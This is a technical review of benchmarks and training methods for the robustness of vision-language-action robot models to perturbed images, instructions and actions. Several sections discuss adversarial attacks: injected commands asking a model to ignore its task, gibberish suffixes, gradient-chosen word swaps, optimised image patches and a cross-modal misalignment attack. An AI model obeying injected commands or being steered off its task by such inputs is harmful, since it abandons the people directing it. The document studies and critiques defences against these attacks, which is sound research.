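*Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) includes a small test, Goal-100, which combines each of 100 starting scenes from the Goal suite with the usual instruction, a paraphrase and the instruction for another task. Any difference in behaviour within a set of three must come from the words or from chance, because the starting scene is the same. However, the other task is also one of the suite's ten training tasks, so a model could pass by matching instructions to memorised movements. Goal-100 can therefore detect a model that ignores language, but not one that only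 recognises requests it was trained on. LIBERO-CF is a stricter test of this because its instructions call for tasks that the fine-tuning data barely covered or left out.

Tests of changed instructions can also make a model look worse than it is. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that success falls from over 90% to 0.0% and that models behave the same even when the instruction is gibberish. Chen and colleagues found that the released evaluation code took the instruction from the name of the task file. The model kept receiving the original instruction while the simulator scored the changed task, so even a model with perfect understanding would have failed. The maintainers have acknowledged the error, and the claim about gibberish needs to be retested with corrected code.

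Chen and colleagues corrected the code for their own tests. To check that the changed tasks were possible, they wrote a script that read the object's name from the instruction, looked up its true position in the simulator and fetched it. The script completed 90 of 100 changed tasks on the Object suite, where π0.5 completed 11.0%.

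## What happens when image and instruction are perturbed together?

LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-Para change one thing at a time. A robot in a kitchen may face several disturbances at once, such as poor light and a request garbled by a speech recogniser. Two disturbances will usually do more harm than one, but separate tests would still be enough if we could predict the combined harm from the separate effects.

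Perturbing the image and instruction together sometimes does more damage than their separate effects predict. With one garbled instruction and a mild change of colours, OpenVLA succeeds about half as often as the separate effects predict. The same combination does no extra damage to OpenVLA-OFT or π0.

### What the separate effects predict

Let $S_0$ be the success rate on clean inputs, $S_T$ the rate with only the instruction perturbed and $S_I$ the rate with only the image perturbed. The garbled instruction preserves a share $S_T/S_0$ of the successes, and the degraded image preserves a share $S_I/S_0$. If the two act independently, the shares multiply, and the success rate with both is

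$$S_{TI}\;=\;S_0\cdot\frac{S_T}{S_0}\cdot\frac{S_I}{S_0}\;=\;\frac{S_T\,S_I}{S_0}.$$

The earlier calculation of how errors accumulate leads to the same rule. If each perturbation adds its own small chance of a fatal error at every step, the chance of getting through the whole task without either kind of error is the product of the chances of avoiding each.

This rule can fail for averages over many tasks even when the perturbations don't interact. Suppose half the tasks fail whenever the instruction is garbled, and the other half fail whenever something covers part of the image. Each perturbation alone gives 50% success, so the rule predicts 25% for both together, but every task fails when both are applied.

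A stricter test allows for this. In the worst case without interaction, the two perturbations ruin entirely different attempts, so their losses add up and success falls to $S_T+S_I-S_0$. If success falls below that limit, some attempts must have failed only because both inputs were perturbed. (This assumes that a perturbation never turns a failure into a success.)

### A garbled instruction with a degraded image

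Xie and colleagues measured the success rates needed for this comparison but did not make it themselves. They combined a "gibberish suffix", random characters added to the end of the instruction, with colour jitter, which alters brightness, contrast and saturation, and with random occlusion, which hides parts of the image. The table gives success rates in percent, with predictions from the multiplication rule. "Trained" means fine-tuned with STRONG-VLA.

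| Model | Image perturbation | Clean | Suffix only | Image only | Both, predicted | Both, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Colour jitter | 70.25 | 25.75 | 66.50 | 24.4 | 12.00 |
| OpenVLA | Occlusion | 70.25 | 25.75 | 35.75 | 13.1 | 6.00 |
| OpenVLA, trained | Colour jitter | 69.25 | 65.25 | 68.25 | 64.3 | 61.25 |
| OpenVLA, trained | Occlusion | 69.25 | 65.25 | 39.75 | 37.5 | 32.75 |
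| OpenVLA-OFT | Colour jitter | 96.50 | 93.00 | 94.50 | 91.1 | 95.25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Occlusion | 96.50 | 93.00 | 94.50 | 91.1 | 93.50 |
| π0 | Colour jitter | 89.75 | 39.00 | 91.50 | 39.8 | 41.25 |
| π0 | Occlusion | 89.75 | 39.00 | 87.25 | 37.9 | 39.75 |

Untrained OpenVLA succeeds about half as often as predicted with either image perturbation, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. All the rates are multiples of 0.25%, which would fit 400 attempts each. If there were 400 independent attempts for each rate, the 95% margin of error is about 6 points for the 12.4-point gap with colour jitter and about 4 points for the 7.1-point gap with occlusion. The trained model's gaps of 3.1 and 4.7 points are small enough to be chance.

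Colour jitter provides the stronger evidence, although it is the milder image perturbation. With jitter, the stricter limit is 25.75 + 66.50 − 70.25 = 22.0%, but OpenVLA succeeded in only 12.0% of attempts. About one attempt in ten therefore seems to have failed only because of the combination, although the margin of error is around 8 points. With occlusion, the limit is below zero, so the suffix and the occlusion may have caused failures on different tasks.

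The extra damage may arise because a model can often rely on the image when the instruction is unhelpful, as the tests with blank instructions showed, and degrading the image would make that harder. This explanation fits occlusion better than colour jitter, which leaves every object in view. Two moderate changes, processed by Llama 2 in the same sequence, may also combine to produce an input far from anything in the training data. Neither explanation has direct experimental support.

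OpenVLA-OFT and π0 do slightly better than predicted under the combined perturbations. This result means little for OpenVLA-OFT, because neither perturbation alone lowers its success rate by more than 3.5 points. It is more informative for π0, because the suffix alone more than halves its success rate and adding an image perturbation then makes almost no difference.

### Injected commands show no consistent excess

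Xie and colleagues also combined image perturbations with an injected command, such as a request to ignore the task. With colour jitter added, untrained OpenVLA succeeded in 56.75% of attempts. The multiplication rule predicts 34% if the command comes at the end of the instruction, 51% if it comes at the start and 57% if it is presented as a system message. The observed rate is not meaningfully below any of these predictions. With occlusion, the observed rate is 21.0% and the three predictions are 18%, 27% and 31%, so whether the combination does more damage than predicted depends on the kind of injection.

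The results for OpenVLA-OFT raise doubts about these comparisons. Each kind of injection alone reduces the model's success rate to below 2%, but with an image perturbation added, the model succeeds in about 24% of attempts. Altering the colours or covering part of the image is unlikely to protect a model from injected commands, so the combined tests may have used different wording or other settings. If they did, the separate rates can't reliably predict the combined ones. The gibberish results come from the same set of experiments, so they also warrant some caution.

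Xie and colleagues conclude that perturbing text and images together is substantially harder for models than perturbing either alone. Their averages don't establish that the two perturbations interact, because the text-only average includes mild edits such as changing "in" to "into", whereas the combined tests perturb text only with gibberish and injected commands. They tested four of the 192 possible pairs of their 12 text and 16 image perturbations.

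### Attacks that target the match between words and image

In *When Alignment Fails*, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) used their test suite, VLA-Fool, to attack both the images and the instructions given to an OpenVLA model fine-tuned on LIBERO. VLA-Fool includes optimised attacks and corruptions. The table shows the range of failure rates within each group of attacks, with each attack's rate averaged over the LIBERO suites tested.

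| Input changed | Method | Failure rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Word changes chosen with gradients | 39.9–79.2 |
| Instruction | Fixed additions at the start or end | 40.5–82.3 |
| Image | Optimised patch on an object in the scene | 75.4 |
| Image | Optimised patch on the robot arm | 100 |
| Image | Six kinds of noise | 48.5–84.9 |
| Both | Cross-modal misalignment | 95.6–100 |

The last attack aims to break the correspondence between words and parts of the image. Let $\mathbf p_i$ be the embedding of image patch $i$ and $\mathbf w_j$ the embedding of word token $j$, with primes for the perturbed versions. Yan and colleagues look for changes that maximise

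$$\mathcal L_{\text{mis}}=\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big|\cos(\mathbf p_i,\mathbf w_j)-\cos(\mathbf p'_i,\mathbf w'_j)\big|,$$

where $N$ and $M$ are the numbers of patches and tokens. The cosine measures how similar two embeddings are, so the loss is high when the pattern of similarities between words and patches has changed a lot. The formula contains no term for the robot's action, yet nearly every attempt fails.

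These results don't show that attacking both inputs does extra damage. The patch on the robot arm already makes every attempt fail, so a second perturbation can't raise the failure rate. A test for interaction would need to apply each perturbation separately and then both together at the same strength, with each one weak enough on its own that the robot sometimes succeeds. The misalignment attack doesn't provide this test, because it has its own objective and there are no separate failure rates for its two halves.

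It is also unclear whether the robot should have carried on with the same task. The misalignment results are in a grid with LIBERO suites on both axes and an empty diagonal, which suggests that Yan and colleagues paired instructions from one suite with scenes from another, where the requested objects may be missing. Some of the instruction attacks also change the task, by adding "not" or replacing "red" with "blue", so a robot that then fails the original task has not necessarily made a mistake.

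The failure rates are uncertain. They include failures that would have happened without an attack, and Yan and colleagues don't report the failure rate on clean inputs for comparison. The OpenVLA model that Kim and colleagues evaluated fails 46.3% of Long tasks on clean inputs, more than the 33.33% that VLA-Fool records on Long under one kind of noise. Many of the percentages are consistent with 24, 30 or 42 attempts, so the margin of error for a single suite could be as large as 20 points. For speckle noise, the results table gives an average failure rate of 53.81%, but the text gives 83.3%.

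Yan and colleagues claim that breaking the match between words and image is "sufficient and necessary" for failure. The high failure rates could support "sufficient", but to support "necessary" they would have to show that the robot does not fail under attacks that leave the match intact.

### Two, four and eight disturbances at once

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (*VLA-GAUGE*, 2026) tested 12 models on larger combinations of disturbances in 270 simulated scenarios. They left the instructions unchanged and used three kinds of disturbance: visual (such as noise or a new background), spatial (such as a moved camera) and control (such as errors added to the robot's movements). Their robustness score is a model's performance as a percentage of its performance without the disturbances, so 100 means no loss.

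To choose the combinations, they first tested single factors in 18 scenarios with two models, π0.5 and DeepThinkVLA. They then added factors one by one, starting with the mildest, and discarded any combination that reduced both models' scores to zero. For each number of categories, they kept the remaining combination that harmed both models most.

| Categories | Factors | Mean score, 12 models | π0.5 | OpenVLA-OFT | GR00T1.5 | X-VLA |
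|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2: starting pose, action noise | 16.5 | 43.0 | 10.3 | 14.1 | 52.4 |
| Spatial and control | 4: object size, image shift, camera height, action noise | 8.5 | 17.7 | 9.9 | 17.6 | 3.5 |
| All three | 8, including occlusion, image noise and lighting | 2.9 | 4.9 | 2.9 | 7.7 | 0.9 |

The mean score falls as the number of categories rises, but the larger combinations don't always include every factor in the smaller ones. The four-factor combination drops the changed starting pose, and GR00T1.5 scores higher on it than on the two-factor combination. Even without disturbances, the 12 models complete only 22.3% of these tasks on average. At that success rate, a score of 2.9 would mean fewer than one success in a hundred attempts. Xiao and colleagues deliberately selected harmful combinations, so the scores don't measure how a typical mix of disturbances would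 affect a robot.

A rough calculation from the single-factor results gives no sign that combining the factors does more damage than their separate effects would predict. At the most harmful settings, π0.5 and DeepThinkVLA averaged 30.4 with action noise, 64.2 with a shifted image and 68.1 with a resized object. Multiplying these scores as proportions predicts a combined score of 13.3, without counting the change in camera height. With all four factors combined, the two models averaged 15.6. The comparison is loose because the scenarios and some settings differed, but the low combined score can be explained without an interaction between the factors.

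Xiao and colleagues also tested whether training on combinations helps. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 11,250 successful runs under variants of the four-factor combination, and its score in 11 held-out scenarios rose by 31.8 points. Training on LIBERO-Plus data, which contains more runs but perturbs only one factor at a time, raised the score by 10.9 points. However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of combinations, because the first training set also contained the same four factors as the test. A fairer comparison would train on those four factors one at a time, in the same scenarios.

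### What scores for one input at a time miss

Scores from perturbing the image and the instruction separately can hide a weakness. When the gibberish suffix and colour jitter are combined, OpenVLA does far worse than predicted, while the prediction for π0 is nearly right. The separate scores don't show this difference between the models.

Scores on each perturbation alone can also understate the benefit of training. STRONG-VLA perturbs at most one input in any training example, yet it raises OpenVLA's success with the suffix and colour jitter combined from 12.00% to 61.25%. That gain of 49.25 points exceeds the sum of the gains with the suffix alone (39.50 points) and jitter alone (1.75 points). So a model doesn't always have to train on combinations to cope with them, at least when one of the two perturbations is mild. But learning to ignore a gibberish suffix cannot restore missing visual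 information, and when occlusion replaces jitter, the trained model reaches only 32.75%, in line with its 39.75% under occlusion alone.

To detect such effects, a benchmark needs four conditions for each pair of perturbations: clean inputs, a perturbed instruction, a perturbed image, and both. The tasks, starting positions and perturbation strengths have to match across the four. Results for each attempt would be more useful than averages, because researchers could count the cases where the model succeeds under each perturbation alone but fails under both together.

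## How does training on all perturbations at once work?

The simplest form of joint training draws the perturbations at random and trains on them in a single stage. For π0, this lowered average success under 17 kinds of disturbance from 62.6% to 61.8%, and lowered success on instructions with typing errors and distracting remarks by 22.5 percentage points. RobustVLA, a more elaborate form of joint training, raised the average to 76.6% but lowered success on unperturbed inputs by half a percentage point.

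Both results come from *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced RobustVLA and was presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. (A different method, based on reinforcement learning, has the same name.) RobustVLA adds two terms to π0's usual training loss, one for noise in the robot's actions and one for perturbed inputs. A selection rule picks the input perturbation for each training step. Every step updates the same weights with all three losses, so the training isn't separated by stage, component or route.

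### The 17 disturbances

Guo and colleagues sort the disturbances into four groups:

- **Action (five types).** These alter the robot's commands after the model has produced them. Each number in a command can range from −1 to 1. Uniform noise adds a random value of up to 0.04 in either direction, and Gaussian noise adds values from a bell curve. A bias adds 0.03 to every number at every step, as a worn motor might. Random flips replace about 5% of the numbers with an extreme value, and spikes shift about 5% of them by 1.
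- **Observation (six types).** The image suffers Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 70 (on a brightness scale from 0 to 255), 10% dead pixels, a mild blur, colour changes of up to 40%, a rotation of up to 20 degrees, or a shift of up to 15% of its size.
- **Environment (three types).** A force of 200 newtons pushes the robot every 40 to 50 steps, three irrelevant objects stand near the target or the goal, or the light keeps changing direction and strength.
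- **Instruction (three types).** A lexical change swaps in synonyms, such as "ebony bowl" for "black bowl". A syntactic change rebuilds the sentence, for example as a polite question. An "adversarial prompt" adds typing errors and stray remarks such as "I think you can do IT, maybe?"

Despite their name, the adversarial prompts are corruptions, not optimised attacks. The five action disturbances and the external force change what the robot does rather than what the model receives, so they are not perturbations in the sense used so far. They test whether the model can continue the task after a movement goes wrong.

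Guo and colleagues conclude that action is the most fragile of the four. π0's success rate fell to 52.4% when action noise reached 2.5% of the range of possible actions, and it failed completely at 5%. Image noise became a serious problem only at high levels. This ranking depends on treating 5% of the action range as comparable to 5% of the range of pixel brightness, which is arbitrary.

The paper's printed standard deviation for the Gaussian action noise, 0.3, is also doubtful. It is three times the level at which π0 failed completely, yet π0 still succeeds in 31.4% of attempts under this noise. The intended value may have been 0.03.

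### Training on the worst action noise

π0's flow-matching loss trains the network to output $A-\epsilon$, the direction from random noise $\epsilon$ to a demonstrated chunk of actions $A$. RobustVLA also adds a small change $\delta$ to the demonstrated actions and searches for the $\delta$ that makes the loss as large as possible:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{out}}=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 0.03}\mathbb E\,\big\|v_\theta(\hat A^\tau,o)-(A+\delta-\epsilon)\big\|^2,\qquad \hat A^\tau=\tau(A+\delta)+(1-\tau)\epsilon.$$

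Here $o$ stands for the images and the instruction, and $v_\theta$ for the network's output. No number in $\delta$ may exceed 0.03 in size, and PGD searches for the worst $\delta$ in three steps of 0.01. (Guo and colleagues write the direction with the opposite sign, which doesn't change the method.)

An invented example shows the effect. Suppose the network misses one component of the correct direction by 0.05, so the squared error is 0.0025. Moving the target a further 0.03 away from the network's answer raises the squared error to 0.08², or 0.0064. If we ignore the small change in the network's own input, a miss of size $r$ now costs

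$$(|r|+0.03)^2=r^2+0.06\,|r|+0.0009.$$

Squared error already penalises large misses heavily. The added term $0.06\,|r|$ grows more slowly than $r^2$, so it gives small misses more weight relative to large ones than ordinary training does. The formula therefore only partly supports Guo and colleagues' description of this method as a way to penalise outliers, the demonstrations that the model fits worst. Their other interpretation, that noisy targets keep the model from fitting one exact movement too closely, matches the formula better.

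RobustVLA changes the demonstrated action but not the image that goes with it, so it doesn't directly teach the robot to recover once it has strayed from the demonstrated paths. This may be why it helps less against action noise than against perturbed inputs.

The search for $\delta$ also assumes that a higher flow-matching loss means a higher risk of failure. Guo and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between the worst-case loss and success under action noise. The success rates range from 44.5% to 53.3%. These are also the averages for untreated π0 and RobustVLA in a comparison of four noise settings, so the correlation is probably based on only four points. Those points compare whole models, so they can't show that the $\delta$ with the highest loss is the one most likely to make a task fail.

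### Requiring the same action from a perturbed input

For its second added term, RobustVLA perturbs the input and keeps the demonstrated action as the target:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{in}}=\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty\le 8/255}\mathbb E\,\big\|v_\theta(A^\tau,\omega(o)+\eta)-(A-\epsilon)\big\|^2.$$

The function $\omega$ applies one type of perturbation, such as dead pixels or a synonym. PGD then adds an optimised disturbance $\eta$ that shifts each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255.

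The full loss is $\mathcal L_{\pi_0}+\lambda_{\text{in}}\mathcal L_{\text{in}}+\lambda_{\text{out}}\mathcal L_{\text{out}}$, where $\mathcal L_{\pi_0}$ is the ordinary loss on clean inputs and both weights equal 1. Guo and colleagues present this as an application of TRADES, but TRADES compares the outputs on clean and perturbed inputs with each other. RobustVLA compares both with the demonstration, so it encourages consistency between them only indirectly.

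Guo and colleagues trained for 30,000 steps with 32 examples per step, the same as for π0. They updated all the weights of the action expert, but in the vision-language part they trained only a small set of added weights, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). In their pseudocode, each step passes the data through the network seven times, once for the clean loss and three times for each of the searches over $\delta$ and $\eta$. Each step therefore takes much more computation than a step of plain π0 training, and no experiment gives plain π0 or random augmentation the same total computation. Running the finished model takes no longer than running π0, about 11 seconds per attempt.

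### How the bandit rule picks a perturbation

A model may learn to cope with one perturbation quickly and need much more practice with another, so spending equal time on each is wasteful. Dividing the training time by hand would take a lot of trial and error. Guo and colleagues treat the choice of perturbation as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler has to divide the plays between the machine that has paid best so far and machines tried only a few times.

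In RobustVLA, each machine is a type of input perturbation, and its payout $r$ is the amount by which the perturbation raises the flow-matching loss on the same examples. The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule picks the perturbation with the highest score:

$$\omega_*=\arg\max_{\omega}\left[r_n(\omega)+\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{N_n(\omega)}}\,\right].$$

Here $n$ is the number of steps so far, and $N_n(\omega)$ is the number of those steps that used perturbation $\omega$. The square root is a bonus that shrinks as a perturbation is used more, and $\alpha$, which Guo and colleagues set to 1, controls the size of the bonus.

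Suppose after ten steps the rule has chosen dead pixels five times, colour jitter three times and synonyms twice. The numbers in this example are invented. Each cell of the table is the sum of the reward and the bonus.

| Steps so far | Dead pixels | Colour jitter | Synonyms | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 + 0.68 = 1.58 | 0.40 + 0.88 = 1.28 | 0.10 + 1.07 = 1.17 | Dead pixels |
| 11 | 0.50 + 0.63 = 1.13 | 0.40 + 0.89 = 1.29 | 0.10 + 1.09 = 1.19 | Colour jitter |
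| 12 | 0.50 + 0.64 = 1.14 | 0.30 + 0.79 = 1.09 | 0.10 + 1.11 = 1.21 | Synonyms |
| 13 | 0.50 + 0.65 = 1.15 | 0.30 + 0.80 = 1.10 | 0.60 + 0.92 = 1.52 | Synonyms |

Dead pixels do the most harm at first, so the rule chooses them. After some training on them, the harm they do drops to 0.50, and the rule switches to colour jitter. It then chooses synonyms only because of their large bonus. The new measurement shows that synonyms do far more harm than the earlier estimate of 0.10, so the rule keeps choosing them.

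The implementation also rescales the rewards by their running average and spread, counts only the last 100 steps, and applies the bonus only after a perturbation has been sampled ten times. The pseudocode updates the rule with the loss multiplied by −1, which, taken literally, would favour the least harmful perturbation. This is probably a misprint, because the formula and the explanation in the text both favour the most harmful one.

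The rule measures harm by the loss, not by failed tasks. If a perturbation hides information the robot needs, the loss on it will stay high however long the network trains, and the rule may keep choosing it with little benefit. Guo and colleagues don't report how often the rule chose each perturbation, so it is unclear whether this happened.

### What each version did for π0

The table shows LIBERO success rates in percent. Random augmentation trains π0 on randomly selected input perturbations. The version without the bandit keeps RobustVLA's other parts.

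| Disturbance | π0 | Random augmentation | RobustVLA without bandit | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 96.0 | 94.8 | 94.9 | 95.5 |
| Action: uniform noise | 63.5 | 61.2 | 69.5 | 69.8 |
| Action: Gaussian noise | 31.4 | 30.1 | 35.9 | 36.0 |
| Action: bias | 23.0 | 27.6 | 41.3 | 42.3 |
| Action: random flips | 52.7 | 48.5 | 57.6 | 58.7 |
| Action: spikes | 51.7 | 54.2 | 62.3 | 59.7 |
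| Image: Gaussian noise | 51.4 | 64.1 | 84.3 | 93.8 |
| Image: dead pixels | 20.8 | 54.5 | 78.5 | 93.8 |
| Image: blur | 93.7 | 88.7 | 95.2 | 95.5 |
| Image: colour jitter | 61.7 | 54.0 | 62.3 | 69.5 |
| Image: rotation | 73.3 | 85.9 | 70.7 | 94.4 |
| Image: shift | 74.6 | 72.3 | 62.3 | 92.7 |
| External force | 37.1 | 31.9 | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Irrelevant objects | 93.1 | 80.8 | 91.2 | 94.2 |
| Lighting | 94.3 | 89.0 | 92.4 | 95.6 |
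| Instruction: lexical | 78.7 | 78.8 | 77.1 | 91.3 |
| Instruction: syntactic | 84.7 | 72.3 | 83.6 | 93.9 |
| Instruction: adversarial prompts | 79.2 | 56.7 | 74.6 | 80.2 |
| Average of the 17 | 62.6 | 61.8 | 69.3 | 76.6 |

Random augmentation raised success under some image perturbations, most of all dead pixels, where the gain was 33.7 points. But it cut success under adversarial prompts from 79.2% to 56.7%, and by about 12 points each under syntactic changes and irrelevant objects. Success on clean inputs fell by only 1.2 points, so testing only on clean inputs would have missed most of these losses.

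Guo and colleagues suggest that this model overfitted to a few easy perturbations. That would explain why its performance on the others didn't improve, but it is less clear why it got worse, since random selection should have included those perturbations too. Training on noisy images may have interfered with how the model handles language, because both rely on the same weights in the vision-language part. The experiment doesn't test this explanation. A test would require training on perturbed images alone and on perturbed instructions alone, with the same random selection.

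The bandit adds 7.3 points to RobustVLA's average. It raises average success from 75.6% to 90.0% over the six image perturbations and from 78.4% to 88.5% over the three instruction perturbations. Under the five kinds of action noise, average success is 53.3% with or without the bandit, because the bandit governs only the inputs. Without it, RobustVLA does 2.4 points worse than untreated π0 on perturbed instructions, and a shifted image lowers success to 62.3% instead of 74.6%. Guo and colleagues don't describe how the version without the bandit selects its perturbations, but random selection seems likely.

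RobustVLA does better than π0 on all 17 disturbances, by an average of 14.0 points in this table, but the gains are uneven. Dead pixels (73.0 points) and image noise (42.4 points) account for almost half of the total gain, and the average over the other 15 types is 8.1 points. Four gains are below two points, including the one under adversarial prompts. The gain in the paper's abstract is 12.6 points because the baseline there is BYOVLA, which edits the camera image before π0 receives it.

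The results are better evidence for robustness to seen perturbations than to unseen ones. The bandit appears to draw its candidates from the same set of perturbations that Guo and colleagues use for testing, and RobustVLA gains an average of 17.2 points over the 11 input perturbations. It gains an average of 8.0 points over the five kinds of action noise and the external force. Training used worst-case action noise instead of the flips and spikes used in testing, and it never included an external force. The gain under external force is 3.7 points.

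RobustVLA's advantage over π0 generally grows with the strength of the disturbance. It rises from 1.9 points with image noise at 3.9% of the possible range to 74.7 points at 35%, and from 1.3 points with action noise at 0.5% to 8.7 points at 5%. Since π0 failed completely with 5% action noise in the earlier test, RobustVLA probably still fails in about nine attempts out of ten at that level.

On the Long suite, RobustVLA raises success by 19.6 points on average, but the gain is 39.9 points under image perturbations and only 4.3 under perturbed instructions.

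### Other models and combined disturbances

OpenVLA outputs discrete tokens, so RobustVLA needs a different kind of action noise. Guo and colleagues shift the demonstrated action before sorting it into bins, choosing the shift that raises the loss most without going beyond the neighbouring bins. The average over the 17 disturbances rises from 34.4% to 47.6%.

As with π0, almost half of OpenVLA's gain comes from image noise, where success rises from 0.8% to 60.9%, and dead pixels, where it rises from 21.6% to 68.9%. Success with rotated images rises only from 22.3% to 26.6%, whereas π0 trained with RobustVLA handles them almost as well as clean images. Guo and colleagues publish no clean success rate for OpenVLA in this comparison, so the finding that robustness training barely lowers clean success applies only to π0.

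Guo and colleagues also combined disturbances on π0, randomly pairing one that affects the model's input with one that affects its output. They used the same random choices for every method. RobustVLA's success rate was 14.5 points higher than π0's, close to its average advantage under single disturbances. The test doesn't measure how well RobustVLA performs when the image and instruction are perturbed together, because each pair contains only one perturbed input.

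There is little evidence on how much newer models would gain from this kind of training. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a recent benchmark of perturbed LIBERO tasks, covers seven public models but not RobustVLA. Results on LIBERO-Plus suggest that some newer models have less to gain from perturbed training data. The model in *Libra-VLA* (2026) scores 79.5% on LIBERO-Plus after training only on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations, and 82.3% after further training on the LIBERO-Plus training set. π0 scores 67.4% after training on the same perturbed data, well below the newer model's score without it.

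### Tests on a robot arm

Guo and colleagues also tested RobustVLA on a physical arm with an outside camera and a wrist camera. The four tasks involved picking up bowls, placing bread on a plate and putting a cup next to a plate. After fine-tuning on 25 demonstrations per task, every method succeeded in all undisturbed attempts.

Most of the disturbances were physical. The researchers changed the lighting with a neon light, placed unrelated objects in the scene, altered the motor calibration and interfered with the data connection to the arm. A speech recogniser transcribed spoken instructions that included dialect, unusual word order or irrelevant remarks. But the image noise was the same artificial kind as in the simulator, and the researchers left out the external force because it could have damaged the robot.

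Each method had 10 trials per task for each of the four groups of disturbances, or 160 trials in total. RobustVLA succeeded in 105 more trials than the best baseline, a difference of 65.6 percentage points, which is too large to be due to chance.

The advantage is much larger than the 14.0 points on LIBERO. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the small number of demonstrations, which leads ordinary models to overfit. To check, they repeated the first task with more data:

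| Demonstrations | π0 (%) | RobustVLA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 37.5 | 92.5 |
| 50 | 60.0 | 92.5 |
| 100 | 65.0 | 95.0 |

More demonstrations help π0, which supports the explanation, but a gap remains. The percentages are consistent with 40 trials each, which would make the rise from 92.5% to 95.0% one more success. If the trials are independent, the 30-point difference at 100 demonstrations has a margin of error of about 16 points. The tests on the physical arm used only π0 and BYOVLA as baselines, so they don't show whether ordinary random augmentation would have produced much of the same gain when demonstrations are scarce.

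### Does clean performance require separate stages?

One argument for separating training into stages is that perturbed and clean inputs change the network's weights in different ways. Xie and colleagues argue that VLA models benefit from separating robustness training from task training. RobustVLA shows that a single stage can also preserve clean performance, at least on π0. Clean performance dropped from 96.0% to 95.5%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, since even 2,000 attempts per model would leave a margin of error of more than one point.

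The small drop in clean success depends on the settings. Guo and colleagues tried several, and clean success ranged from 93.8% to 96.2%. Doubling the limit on $\delta$ to 0.06 lowered it to 93.9% without improving average success under action noise. Raising $\alpha$, the weight of the bandit's bonus, from 1 to 1.5 lowered clean success to 93.8% but raised average success under image perturbations from 90.0% to 90.7%. A joint method can therefore lower clean success by two points or hardly at all, depending on choices that its developers may have made after seeing such results.

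Training on a random mixture of perturbations made the model worse at following perturbed instructions, which is the problem that separating image and instruction perturbations is meant to solve. The bandit avoided this problem within a single stage by choosing which perturbation to train on at each step, while including clean inputs in every step. If staged training beats random mixing, the stages may not be the reason, because a better choice of perturbations can also beat it. A fair test of separation has to compare it with a well-chosen mixture that uses the same perturbations and the same amount of computation.

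## Is it the separation that produces the gain?

STRONG-VLA trains one shared network in two stages. The first uses perturbed text and then perturbed images, with a curriculum that makes the perturbations harder over time, and the final stage uses only clean data. Xie and colleagues credit this separation by stage for the method's robustness. To test this, they trained another copy of OpenVLA on clean and perturbed inputs together. Averaged over their 28 perturbation types, STRONG-VLA's success rate was only 1.4 percentage points higher than the jointly trained model's. Staging alone doesn't explain this gain, because when they kept the stages but stopped controlling the difficulty of the perturbations, success was 3.5 points lower than with joint training.

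### Removing one part at a time

The table shows OpenVLA's success rates in percent, averaged over 7 seen and 5 unseen types of text perturbation, and 12 seen and 4 unseen types of image perturbation. Xie and colleagues used the seen types in training and kept the unseen ones for testing.

| Perturbations | Untreated | Joint training | Stages without the difficulty curriculum | Stages without the final clean stage | STRONG-VLA |
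|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen text | 47.14 | 65.57 | 62.57 | 60.29 | 68.14 |
| Unseen text | 44.85 | 52.70 | 51.85 | 51.30 | 55.80 |
| Seen images | 47.04 | 51.13 | 46.10 | 45.00 | 51.25 |
| Unseen images | 68.56 | 67.44 | 64.44 | 64.81 | 68.63 |

Joint training achieves most of the improvement. It raises the average over all 28 perturbation types by 7.6 points, compared with 9.0 for STRONG-VLA. On seen images, the two are almost equal.

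The version without the curriculum is the most direct test of staging. It draws perturbations of any difficulty from the start and still finishes with clean data. It does worse than joint training in all four rows, and worse than the untreated model on perturbed images. Xie and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence for the curriculum, since adding it raises success by 4.0 to 5.6 points. But joint training could also use a curriculum, starting with mild perturbations and making them harder over time.

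STRONG-VLA's first stage already works somewhat like this. The published algorithm perturbs each training example with a probability that rises during training, so the model trains on a mix of clean and perturbed inputs long before the final stage. The description of the version without the curriculum also doesn't specify whether it still trained on text before images. If it didn't, its lower scores could come from losing that order as well as from losing control over difficulty.

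Xie and colleagues say that joint training also reduced success on clean inputs, but they don't report clean success rates in their ablation. Their argument depends on these rates because they present separation as a way to gain robustness without losing clean performance. STRONG-VLA scores 69.25% on clean inputs. If the jointly trained model scored 60%, separation would have a clear benefit even if both models were equally robust, but if it scored 69%, separation would make almost no difference on clean inputs.

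The ablations cover only OpenVLA. For OpenVLA-OFT and π0, the main test of the 28 perturbation types compares STRONG-VLA only with the untreated models, so any gain there may come from training on perturbed inputs in any order.

### How much of the difference could be chance?

If Xie and colleagues ran 400 attempts per perturbation type, as the 0.25-point steps in their success rates suggest, the seen-text average rests on 2,800 attempts per model. If two models succeed at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ in $n$ independent attempts each, the standard error of the difference is

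$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

Xie and colleagues publish no error estimates. The standard errors below are rough calculations from their success rates and assume 400 attempts per type.

| Perturbations | Attempts per model | Extra successes over joint training | Gain (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen text | 2,800 | 72 | 2.57 | 1.3 |
| Unseen text | 2,000 | 62 | 3.10 | 1.6 |
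| Seen images | 4,800 | 6 | 0.12 | 1.0 |
| Unseen images | 1,600 | 19 | 1.19 | 1.6 |

Both text gains are about twice their standard error, which is roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance. The gain on unseen images is smaller than its standard error, and the gain on seen images is only six more successes in 4,800 attempts. The version without the curriculum does worse than joint training on seen images by almost five standard errors, a gap that is much less likely to be due to chance.

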